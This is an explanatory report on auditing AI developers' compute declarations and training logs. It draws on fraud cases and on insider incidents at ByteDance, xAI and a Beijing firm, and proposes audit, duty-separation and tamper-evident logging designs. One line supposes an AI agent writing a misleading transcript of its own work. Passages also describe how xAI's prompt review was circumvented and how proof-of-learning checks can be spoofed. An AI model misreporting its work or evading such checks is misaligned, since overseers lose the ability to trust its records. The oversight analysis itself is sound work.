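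The criminal trial of three former Wirecard managers began in Munich in December 2022, and the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026). Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says he is innocent and that the partner business was real. He blames Jan Marsalek, a former board member who disappeared in 2020, for diverting the profits. In September 2026 the presiding judge called this theory speculation, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. The other defendants are Oliver Bellenhaus, who has confirmed the main charges and is the prosecution's chief witness, and the former head of accounting. If the court convicts them, it could also confiscate nearly €39 million from Braun, just over €6 million from Bellenhaus and more than €600,000 from the former head of accounting.

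### What this requires of an AI developer's auditors

The WorldCom case suggests that internal auditors can expose fraud by executives only if they can read the original records without asking permission and report to the board without going through the people they are auditing. The Wirecard case suggests that external confirmation works only if the auditor contacts the third party directly, using contact details the company did not supply. Even then, it fails if the third party, such as a cloud provider, takes part in the fraud.

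*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and carries out a board-approved plan of work. Internal auditors could examine the models themselves, the systems around them (including logs and access controls), or the company's decision-making, including whether its public disclosures are accurate. Falsified records would mostly fall under the last two of these.

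The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets each company choose who does the assessing, so a company can sign it without having an internal audit team.

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues point out that at an AI developer this could increase the risk of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, or letting them work in secure rooms for limited periods. These precautions make sense for weights, but an auditor checking chip-hours doesn't need the weights, so the case for permanent, read-only access to job logs and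 cloud bills is much stronger. If sessions need approval, it should not come from the executives whose records the auditor wants to see. Otherwise, an executive could repeat Myers's instruction to the ledger administrator.

**Staffing.** The options are employees, an outside firm, or a mixture of the two.

- Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may suspect them of marking their own homework. Engineers who move into the audit team may also end up checking controls they helped to build.
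- An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner. However, it knows less about the company's systems, requires the company to share more sensitive information, and may want to sell it other services.
- A mixed team combines inside knowledge with outside expertise, at the price of more coordination and some confusion over who is responsible for what.

Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. This seems reasonable, but one version of it would be weak against executive override. In that version, only the internal auditors might see the most sensitive material, while the outsiders rely on validated answers and checklists. Gomez and colleagues cite a review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses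 to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence. That may suit a technical risk assessment, but Cooper's team received incomplete answers from people who knew about the false entries, and the team could settle the matter only by checking the ledger.

High-risk areas typically get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues think this may be too infrequent for AI companies, where models and staff change quickly, but more frequent audits would take engineers and safety staff away from their work. They propose continuous automated checks, plus extra six-to-eight-week reviews when something unexpected happens. The automated checks are expensive to build, and someone has to audit their software.

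Annual audits are also too predictable. WorldCom's staff knew which account Andersen planned to examine and emptied it beforehand. When Sullivan learned of Cooper's early audit, he asked for time to tidy up. A few unannounced checks each year would probably deter executives more than a longer audit on a date they know in advance.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has a team like this. Listed companies normally have internal auditors, so a developer owned by one presumably has access to them, but they may never look at training logs. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks on frontier developers covered company-wide governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. The checks they could identify were mostly security certificates and outside tests of particular models. A company could have an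 internal audit team without publicising it. Its board could show whether it has one by publishing who the head of audit reports to and which records the team can open.

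## Employees who got past internal controls at ByteDance and xAI

The executives at WorldCom and Wirecard had authority over the people who might have stopped them. The insider cases known from AI companies mostly involve more junior people, including an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and at least one employee of xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. There is no public evidence that either company ended up with a false compute declaration or training log. Both cases concern whether rules about who may change a system actually prevent unauthorized changes, which accurate logs depend on.

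### ByteDance: an intern and someone else's training run

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. It confirmed this publicly in October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media. The intern was on its advertising technology team, according to the company statement reported in Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

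Social media posts claimed that the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. The following month it sued him in a Beijing court, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology, as Wang and Jin reported in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

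In an internal disciplinary notice, ByteDance gave the intern's surname as Tian and accused him of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigation, according to an unnamed source cited in Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. A wire report in Insurance Journal (2024) described the alleged target as infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's earlier statement that the damage was confined to a research project.

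Tian Keyu, by then running an AI start-up, gave his own account to Bloomberg in October 2026. He admitted acting wrongly and said he had shut down another intern's running program to free computing power for other researchers. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of the Bloomberg article.

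The ruling, as reported, doesn't settle whether Tian tampered with code or only stopped a program. The difference matters to anyone relying on the log, because the log normally shows that a job was stopped early and which account stopped it. But a job with tampered code may run to the end and produce bad results, leaving a log that looks normal.

### xAI: two unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

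In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The line directed Grok to ignore all sources that mention Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". eWeek reported that he also said code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk was never involved. xAI reversed the change after users complained.

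Babuschkin's explanations leave it unclear what the review was for. If reviewers had to approve the change before it went live, their approval should have served as confirmation, so the employee did not need to ask anyone for it. The reviewers may have checked for software bugs and paid little attention to the wording, or they may have seen the change only after it went live.

On 14 May, at around 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". The company did not disclose who had done it or how.

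xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing software, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt on their own. Publication is a sensible remedy, since users had caught the February change by reading the prompt. But it works only if the published text is the text Grok is actually using. Having Grok load its instructions directly from the published file would remove most of that doubt.

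There is little public evidence on whether the additional checks worked. The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May change was responsible. A dated record of every version of the prompt would help answer such a question by showing investigators which instructions were in use when Grok wrote the reply.

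### A Beijing engineer who still had his old login

Chinese prosecutors have published details of a more destructive case, which went through two courts. The engineer, surnamed Wang, worked on AI-generated short dramas at a technology company in Beijing. Between 23 July and 5 August 2024, his department told staff three times to move their data off one group of servers and said they would then lose the right to use those servers. Wang acknowledged the notices. On 3 September he logged in to the old servers with his old password and used the highest administrator rights to delete files belonging to the company's AI games department.

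Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (星岛头条, 2026). By then the company had lost 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models it had developed. The trial court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. A higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026, according to *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (长江云新闻, 2026).

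Wang said he had thought the data was no longer needed, but evidence from his phone suggested otherwise. He had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's computers, and prosecutors concluded that he deleted the files to make room for it, a motive that server logs could not have revealed. More than a month after the deletion, he told the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again.

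Prosecutors also found that Wang had long used the company's resources for private work, according to 北京新闻's *程序员为干私活，恶意删除公司海量AI核心数据，被判五年十个月* (2026). Private work like this can make a company's compute records wrong without management knowing. It uses chips that somebody pays for, but it is either missing from the records or recorded under a false description.

### Dividing up the work on a training run

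All of these companies appear to have had a rule or normal procedure that the employee ignored. The Beijing company had announced that access would end but left the old password working. Separation of duties, too, is much more useful when software enforces it. A training run has four duties to keep separate.

| Duty | Who might do it | What that person cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Start the job | A research engineer | Edit or delete its log |
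| Confirm its purpose, such as training or hardware testing | Someone in compute planning, outside the project | Start jobs or edit logs |
| Administer the log store | The security team | Start jobs or change their stated purpose |
| Sign the compute total | A compliance officer | Change any of the records behind the total |

The engineer usually knows best what a run is for, so it makes sense for her to propose the purpose when she submits the job and for someone else to confirm it. It is better to settle the purpose before the run than at the end of the year, when staff can see how close the total is to a legal threshold. If the purpose changes later, the system should keep the original entry alongside the new one.

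Any later change to a record should need two people, one to request it and another to approve it. The approver should see the exact wording before and after, and the software should apply only that change. The same rule should cover the settings of the log store, such as which jobs it records and how long it keeps the records. Otherwise an administrator could get around the rule by changing the settings so that a record is never created.

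Engineers who repair a cluster sometimes need privileged access, which lets them do things ordinary users cannot, such as deleting other people's files or switching off logging. They should get it for a stated reason and for a few hours at a time, after which it expires automatically. During a session, the system should copy every command to a store run by another team, and someone on that team should review the session. In an emergency, an engineer could take the access first and explain afterwards, with the recording still running. A tamper-evident log would also make it possible to detect later changes by the people who run the store.

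### One employee, two colleagues and an executive

This design is strongest against an employee acting alone. Wang's administrator rights would have expired about four weeks before he used them. At ByteDance, only a job's owner and the administrators on duty could have stopped it. At xAI, Grok would not have loaded a prompt without a second person's approval. A lone engineer could still give a false purpose at the start, and the person confirming it might not know enough to object. That person therefore needs some technical knowledge of what different kinds of run look like.

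A two-person approval rule fails if the two people collude. Choosing the approver from a rota, and from another team, makes this harder because the person asking cannot pick a friend. Dividing the duties four ways also means most colluding pairs would leave evidence for others to find. If an engineer and the person confirming purposes agreed to call a training run "hardware testing", the log would still show thousands of chips working together for a week. If the engineer and a log administrator removed the run from the log, the cloud company's bill would still include its chip-hours, unless the developer owns its data centre.

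A helper can also make an accurate machine record misleading. In 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage, although the judge later overturned the espionage counts. Prosecutors alleged that Ding had an intern use his Google ID card to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting his own company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If so, the door system would have correctly recorded the use of Ding's card, even though someone else was using it. An approval system has the same weakness if colleagues share passwords or approve whatever a friend sends them.

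The design is much less effective against an executive, who can appoint or replace the people holding all four duties. Executives should at least have no technical power to change the records, so that they would have to order someone else to do it. But staff given such an order may keep quiet about it, as many did at WorldCom, so the developer still needs internal auditors.

The xAI case shows why outsiders would want a record of such orders. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with its answers for political reasons. Babuschkin denied that Musk had any part in the February change, but the public has only the company's word for that. If xAI kept a record of who requested and approved each change, with a copy outside its executives' control, an investigator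 could test the denial.

### The cost to research

Researchers have good reason to dislike these rules. If a developer's staff start 200 jobs a day and checking the purpose of each one takes ten minutes, the checks would take more than 33 hours a day, the work of over four full-time employees. Most of that time would go on small experiments that make almost no difference to the compute total. Researchers would also have to wait for approval. Tian says he bypassed the normal procedure to get computing power for colleagues, and slow approvals would tempt more people to do the same.

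A developer could log every job automatically but require a second person's approval only for large runs and for changes to the records. If the limit were 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold, a run of that size would take 1,000 chips almost three days, assuming each chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Waiting an hour for approval would add less than 2%. Corrections to finished logs should be rare enough for two people to check each one, even for small runs.

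The limit should apply to the total compute behind a model, since a hundred runs just below 10^23 FLOP could together bring one model close to the EU threshold. If only large runs need approval, ordinary security measures would have to deal with most sabotage of small experiments. That seems acceptable if the main purpose is an honest compute total.

A start-up with 15 employees will struggle to find four people for these duties. It could let one person both confirm purposes and sign the total, though this would weaken the protection somewhat. It should be most reluctant to let someone who runs jobs also manage the log store, and it could pay an outside company to hold a copy of the logs that its own engineers cannot edit.

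## The altered database of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory

In January 2019 Russian authorities let the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for international sport, copy the records of Moscow's former anti-doping laboratory. Somebody had been altering those records for weeks. WADA could prove this because a whistleblower had already supplied an earlier copy and some of the deleted data was still on the laboratory's disks. The fullest public account is *World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency*, the December 2020 award in which the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided the dispute.

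### Two copies of one database

The laboratory kept its test results in a database called LIMS and reported them separately to a system run by WADA. In 2016 Richard McLaren, a law professor investigating for WADA, found that the laboratory had been protecting Russian athletes who doped. When a first test pointed to a banned substance, a deputy sports minister decided whether to protect the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory stopped work on the sample and reported it to WADA as negative. Staff then changed the result in LIMS to match.

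McLaren could not obtain the database, but in October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA an extract covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. The extract still contained suspicious first results that the laboratory had neither followed up nor reported, so staff had evidently falsified their own database less thoroughly than what they sent to WADA.

WADA wanted the original data to confirm these results. In September 2018 it reinstated RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, on condition that RUSADA obtain an authentic copy by the end of the year. A WADA team went to Moscow in December but could not agree terms of access. A team returned from 10 to 17 January 2019, almost four months after the Russian authorities learned what they would have to hand over, and copied more than 23 terabytes.

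The tribunal found that the following had happened in the meantime.

| Date | Changes to the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018, when the first team landed | The system administrator set the LIMS clock back to 2015, deleted at least 450 database backups, filled free space on one disk with zeros and formatted another |
| 1–9 January 2019 | 19,982 files and folders disappeared from the LIMS server and the computers attached to the testing instruments |
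| 8 January | With the clock set to May 2015, an older version replaced the existing database, as if it had been there since that date |
| 9 January | The databases for 2008 to 2011 disappeared |
| 16 January, with WADA's team still copying | The clock on a second server went back to August 2015, and zeros filled the free space on its main disk |

The administrator also deleted many of these commands from the computers' command logs. On 8 January, someone trying to reset the clock to the correct date, 08.01.2019, reversed the day and month and set it to 1 August 2019.

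### What the examiners recovered

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is stored. The contents stay on the disk until other data overwrites them, and an examiner can often recover them by a technique called carving. Filling the free space with zeros makes any contents it overwrites unrecoverable by carving. WADA's investigators and forensic scientists from the University of Lausanne nevertheless recovered parts of the database that somebody had replaced around 8 January.

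They also recovered two deleted backups, dated 6 and 9 January, and compared them. Between those dates, one athlete's recorded ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone, a sign of steroid use, had fallen from more than 4:1 to 2.3:1, below the level that triggers further investigation. The later backup no longer contained a skater's confirmed positive for furosemide, a banned diuretic, or the confirmation of a curler's high testosterone ratio. WADA argued that the earlier backup matched the whistleblower's copy and the later one matched the official copy.

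The clearest evidence of intent came from the database's internal messaging system. Compared with the whistleblower's copy, the official copy had ten extra staff messages, lacked 25 others and worded three differently. The changes made it look as if Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director who had exposed the doping scheme, and his deputy Timofey Sobolevsky had been extorting money from athletes by threatening them with false results. One message to Sobolevsky originally read "Tim, we will soon be giving it". In the official copy, it became a long note from Sobolevsky to Rodchenkov about "creating the appearance of dirty samples". The 25 missing messages incriminated Evgeny Kudryavtsev, a laboratory manager who had been giving evidence against Rodchenkov.

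Even without the whistleblower's copy, the examiners could show that the three messages had been rewritten. Their identification numbers were no longer in chronological order. Where the new text was too long for the original space, the database had split it between two places, which it had done with no other message. A separate table that logged every user action still held the original wording. Somebody had deleted that table, but the examiners recovered it from the disk.

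Raw data from the testing instruments mattered less than one might expect. Russian experts called these files impossible to manipulate and complained that WADA had not systematically compared them with the two databases. But RUSADA itself pointed out that WADA's examiners had no forensic way to tell whether someone had altered a raw file. WADA's investigators also thought someone had doctored the PDF charts of the skater's and curler's tests. The instruments' computers were in the same laboratory as the database, so anyone who could edit the database could probably reach them too.

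### Russia's explanation and the tribunal's answer

RUSADA accepted that the system administrator, Evgeniy Mochalov, had carried out the activities the examiners identified, apart from the changes to the messages. It said these activities were maintenance and had not affected any test results. According to Mochalov, the database had become unstable, and his predecessor had told him to set the clock to a random date in 2015 whenever this happened. He said he removed commands from the log so that he would not run them again by accident. Russian experts said he had deleted the 450 backups to free up disk space.

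The evidence contradicted these explanations. The disk was already about 93% empty. A report by the security company Kaspersky, which RUSADA had filed in its own defence, found no sign of instability in the databases during those weeks. Mochalov had described the January deletions as routine, but the examiners found no similar mass deletion in earlier Januaries. RUSADA said on the eve of the hearing that he had severe pneumonia, so WADA's lawyers could not question him and the tribunal gave his statement very little weight. It thought his failure to tell WADA at the time was enough to reject his account, because WADA and Russia had just been negotiating over how to preserve this evidence.

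Russia was also slow to put its account in writing. Its sports minister told WADA in April 2019 that a technical report was complete, but WADA had to ask for it four times before receiving it in October, according to the Sports Integrity Initiative (2019). That month Russia also supplied extra data to support its explanation. WADA's examiners concluded that somebody had altered this data too, only days before Russia handed it over, and RUSADA offered no substantive reply.

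RUSADA had a better argument about the whistleblower's copy. WADA withheld some files and custody records to protect its source, so RUSADA could not check that the copy was genuine. The tribunal therefore started with the data on the laboratory's own disks. It decided that these data proved the manipulation on their own, and only then used the copy to support the remaining allegations about the messages. WADA's lawyer asked RUSADA's expert, Paul Wang, how messages from a forged copy could have ended up among deleted files in Moscow. Wang's only suggestion was that the whistleblower had planted them. The tribunal's president dismissed it, and Wang then said he had no explanation.

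The tribunal held RUSADA responsible for the changes even though WADA did not accuse it of making them. The tribunal reasoned that a national agency could otherwise escape the rules by blaming its government. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from excusing a doctored training log by saying it could not identify the engineer responsible.

WADA had asked for four years of restrictions, including a ban on flying the Russian flag at major events. The tribunal imposed two years of restrictions and confined them to the Olympics, Paralympics and world championships. WADA (2021) complained that the award did not fully explain the reduction. RUSADA (2021) rejected the findings of manipulation but decided not to challenge the award.

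According to Inside the Games, the data pointed to 298 athletes with the most suspicious samples, and WADA's investigators warned that the tampering, though detected, could still hamper up to 145 cases. A source close to WADA told the publication that some of these cases could be saved but many would fail.

### Building a log that shows later changes

Investigators can detect an altered record by comparing it with an earlier copy, or with a second record made by a different process, that the person who altered it could not change or delete. WADA had this protection largely by luck, since it depended on a whistleblower and an incomplete erasure. An AI developer can arrange it in advance with a tamper-evident log, which uses four well-established techniques from cryptography and record-keeping.

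A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the computer calculates the hash of each new log entry from the entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on everything in the log so far. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records this way in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991).

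Checking one entry in a long chain means recalculating many hashes. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, an auditor can check that entry 2 belongs to the log using the entry itself, the hash of entry 1, and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. With a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough. The developer can therefore show a regulator one training run without revealing the others.

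The developer regularly sends the log's latest fingerprint (its hash or root) to somebody it does not control, such as its auditor, who records the date. If several outsiders receive fingerprints, they should compare them, because the developer could otherwise keep two different logs and show each outsider only one.

The following example replaces SHA-256 with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Each fingerprint is the last four digits of 31 times the previous fingerprint plus the chip-hours in the new entry. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses 1 instead. A week after the fourth run, an engineer changes the second run's entry from 48,600 chip-hours to 4,860.

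| Run | Original chip-hours | Original fingerprint | Chip-hours after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1281 | 1,250 | 1281 |
| 2 | 48,600 | 8311 | 4,860 | 4571 |
| 3 | 730 | 8371 | 730 | 2431 |
| 4 | 9,415 | 8916 | 9,415 | 4776 |

The engineer can recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the new log is perfectly consistent with itself. An auditor who looked only at the log would find nothing wrong. But if the auditor received the number 8916 when the fourth run ended, the log no longer produces it. If the auditor received a number after each run, the first mismatch also shows that the trouble starts at run 2. (This toy method would miss a change of exactly 10,000 chip-hours, which leaves the last four digits the same. SHA-256 has no such known weakness.)

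Somebody who controls a log can rewrite it undetected until its fingerprint has been sent to an outside party. Sending one every hour takes very little bandwidth, because each SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes long. Sending fingerprints to WADA would have made backdating in Moscow much harder, because resetting the laboratory's clock to 2015 could not have put a fingerprint into WADA's files for 2015.

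### Keeping the original text in escrow

With a fingerprint, WADA could have learned that the Moscow database had changed, but not what it had contained before. Someone could also delete a fingerprinted log, leaving the auditor with nothing to compare the fingerprint with. To recover the original entries, the auditor needs a full copy that the developer cannot alter.

Escrow is one way to provide this. The developer encrypts the log and sends it to an outside custodian every day. A third party keeps the key and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a regulator's formal request. The custodian should refuse any developer request to replace or delete a copy before the retention period ends. A dated receipt for each copy would also avoid the dispute over provenance that WADA faced, because nobody would need to protect a secret source.

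Developers may worry that training logs reveal trade secrets, such as the mixture of data or the settings for a run. Most of the records needed to check compute are less sensitive. The developer could give the custodian a record of each job's owner, stated purpose, chips used, and start and end times, along with only a fingerprint of the rest. However, if the developer destroyed the withheld parts, nobody could recover them.

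WADA told the Russian authorities which records it wanted and then waited months for them, which left time to alter the data. A regulator that asks an AI developer for a particular run's logs gives the developer's staff the same opportunity, unless a copy is already held outside the company.

### False entries and missing runs

A tamper-evident log proves that nobody changed an entry after the developer lodged its fingerprint, but not that the entry was true. If the Moscow laboratory had recorded a doped athlete's sample as negative from the start, such a log would have preserved the false result and made it look more trustworthy. The same would happen if an engineer recorded a training run as hardware testing, or if an AI agent wrote a misleading transcript of its own work.

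The log also cannot show a run that nobody entered. If entries are numbered in order, a gap shows that someone later removed one, but a job that bypassed the logging software never had a number. Finding such a job requires comparing the logged runs with an independent total, such as the chip-hours available.

It therefore matters who or what makes the first entry. Falsifying it is harder when software records each job automatically as the chips start work than when an engineer fills in a form at the end of the week.

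### Re-running part of a training run

An auditor can also test whether a log is true by repeating some of the work it describes. Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of steps, each of which depends on the current weights, the next batch of data, the code and its settings. Developers already save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, from time to time so that they can resume after a failure. An auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether the resulting weights match.

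Hengrui Jia and colleagues described a method of this kind in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly so that a model's owner could show that they had trained it. For a compute declaration, the chain of checkpoints would have to start from random weights and end with the model the developer released. The developer should submit a fingerprint of every checkpoint before the auditor chooses which stretches of training to repeat, so that the developer cannot prepare only those stretches.

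Suppose a run used 10^25 FLOP and the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals. Repeating ten of the stretches between checkpoints would take 1% of the original compute, or almost three days on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. If 5% of the stretches were false, ten random checks would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. Fifty checks would raise this to about 92%, but would take more than two weeks on the same chips. The developer would also need about 1.4 petabytes to store 1,000 checkpoints of a model with 100 billion weights, assuming 14 bytes per weight, a typical figure when checkpoints include the information needed to resume training.

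Training is hard to repeat exactly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these small differences grow as training continues. The simplest solution is to accept any result that is close enough, but a cheat can exploit this tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues showed how to construct false training histories that passed the check with much less computation than real training. A developer that wanted to understate its compute might use the same weakness to present a short, invented history that ends with the real model.

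Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh tried to remove the tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The developer trains at higher precision than it needs and records how it rounded certain results, so that the auditor can round them the same way. They obtained exact matches across different types of Nvidia chip, including for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. However, a large modern run spreads a far bigger model over thousands of chips, where the order of calculations is much harder to control.

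Tests that take less compute can help an auditor decide which parts of the training to repeat. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud describe one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), based on the fact that a model tends to do better on data it has recently seen. An auditor can test a checkpoint on the data that the log lists for the preceding steps, and look more closely if the expected improvement is missing.

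None of this detects a training run for which the developer submits no checkpoints. To find such runs, Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory and that inspectors ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared run. This would require trusted software on the chips and a reliable list of who owns them.

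As of 2026, partial re-execution still appears to be a research method. No frontier developer is publicly known to have let an outsider repeat part of a full-scale training run. The EU and state laws on compute and incidents do not appear to require developers to keep the checkpoints this would need. An internal audit team could start sooner, since it could repeat short stretches of training on the developer's own chips without sending the weights or data outside the company.

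## Dummy servers in the Super Micro export case

A list of who owns the world's AI chips is useful only if someone can confirm that the listed locations are correct. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China without an export licence. One was a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, the Californian company that built the servers. Prosecutors allege that the men tried to deceive inspectors by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. One of the three has pleaded guilty, and the co-founder denies the charges.

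### What prosecutors allege

The main public source is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology To China*, which summarises the indictment and states that everything in it is an allegation. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors say the two men told executives at a Southeast Asian company, identified in the indictment as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The third defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, was an outside broker whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

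Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which made it one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers, according to *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Their announcement gives no total for the whole period.

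### How the checks allegedly failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor, working with Company-1's executives to manage access to the sites, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. If the allegations are true, this was management override much like WorldCom's, since a compliance officer would find it hard to maintain a hold against a founder who sat on the board.

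For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real servers. The indictment also says that Sun sent photos and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was off-site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). Replicas don't need to be very convincing if the auditor accepts pictures from the people he is auditing, and pictures of real servers in another company's warehouse would have worked just as well.

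The US Department of Commerce planned its own check for December 2025 to see whether the approved buyer still had the exported servers. Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the August replicas. Prosecutors say the two men unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes.

It is not clear whether the dummy servers fooled the Commerce Department. Prosecutors describe only an attempt to pass the inspection. In a March 2026 letter, after the indictment became public, Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the schemes had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Supermicro, 2026). The company had an interest in suggesting that government inspectors were fooled too, so the prosecutors' narrower claim seems more reliable.

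An earlier investigation had also found nothing. After Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned in 2024, a new director reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had noted. Gerut reports that, according to the company, she saw no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls. The alleged scheme was under way for part of that year, but she was checking whether those 11 shipments had complied with the law when they left. A shipment to a permitted country can leave with valid papers and still end up in China.

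### What exposed the replicas

Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas, and the U.S. Department of Justice published stills from the footage. Prosecutors also cite messages in encrypted apps about how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide this from Super Micro's compliance team and the US authorities. The department did not explain in its announcement how the investigation began, so it is unclear whether the compliance team's suspicions played any part.

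Checking footage like this would add little to the cost of any inspection. An inspector could ask for the warehouse's recordings from the previous week, preferably from the landlord or security firm so that the tenant cannot edit them first.

### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026).

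Liaw's trial is now due in March 2027. The court postponed it after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Sun's plea makes it much more likely that some version of the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or ordered.

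Super Micro is not a defendant and says it was a victim. The Circuit reported that in August 2026, after an investigation by its independent directors, the company announced that it had dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development, and that no current member of senior management had known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who resigned in March. Liang had insisted in May that nobody beyond the indicted employees was involved. The dismissals seem inconsistent with his claim, although the company may have dismissed people for missing warning signs.

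Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports that the country's Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation, and that the company disputes this.

### Checking servers instead of boxes

Counting boxes and reading their labels confirms that the labels match the paperwork, but it is weak evidence that the boxes contain working chips. Better checks exist, though several depend on the customer's cooperation or on rules that nobody has adopted yet.

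| Check | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visit | Ordinary audit practice | The customer must agree in advance to admit inspectors at any time |
| Random sample chosen by the inspector | Ordinary audit practice | May miss a small number of fakes |
| Switching on the sampled servers | Possible now | Needs a suitable power supply and technical staff |
| Cryptographic identification of chips | Built into recent Nvidia data-centre chips | Proves that a chip exists, but not where it is |
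| Location checks | Optional software exists; compulsory tracking still appears to be a proposal | The chip must be running and connected |
| Comparison with electricity use and the maker's records | The data exist, but routine comparison does not appear to | Stored servers use no electricity |

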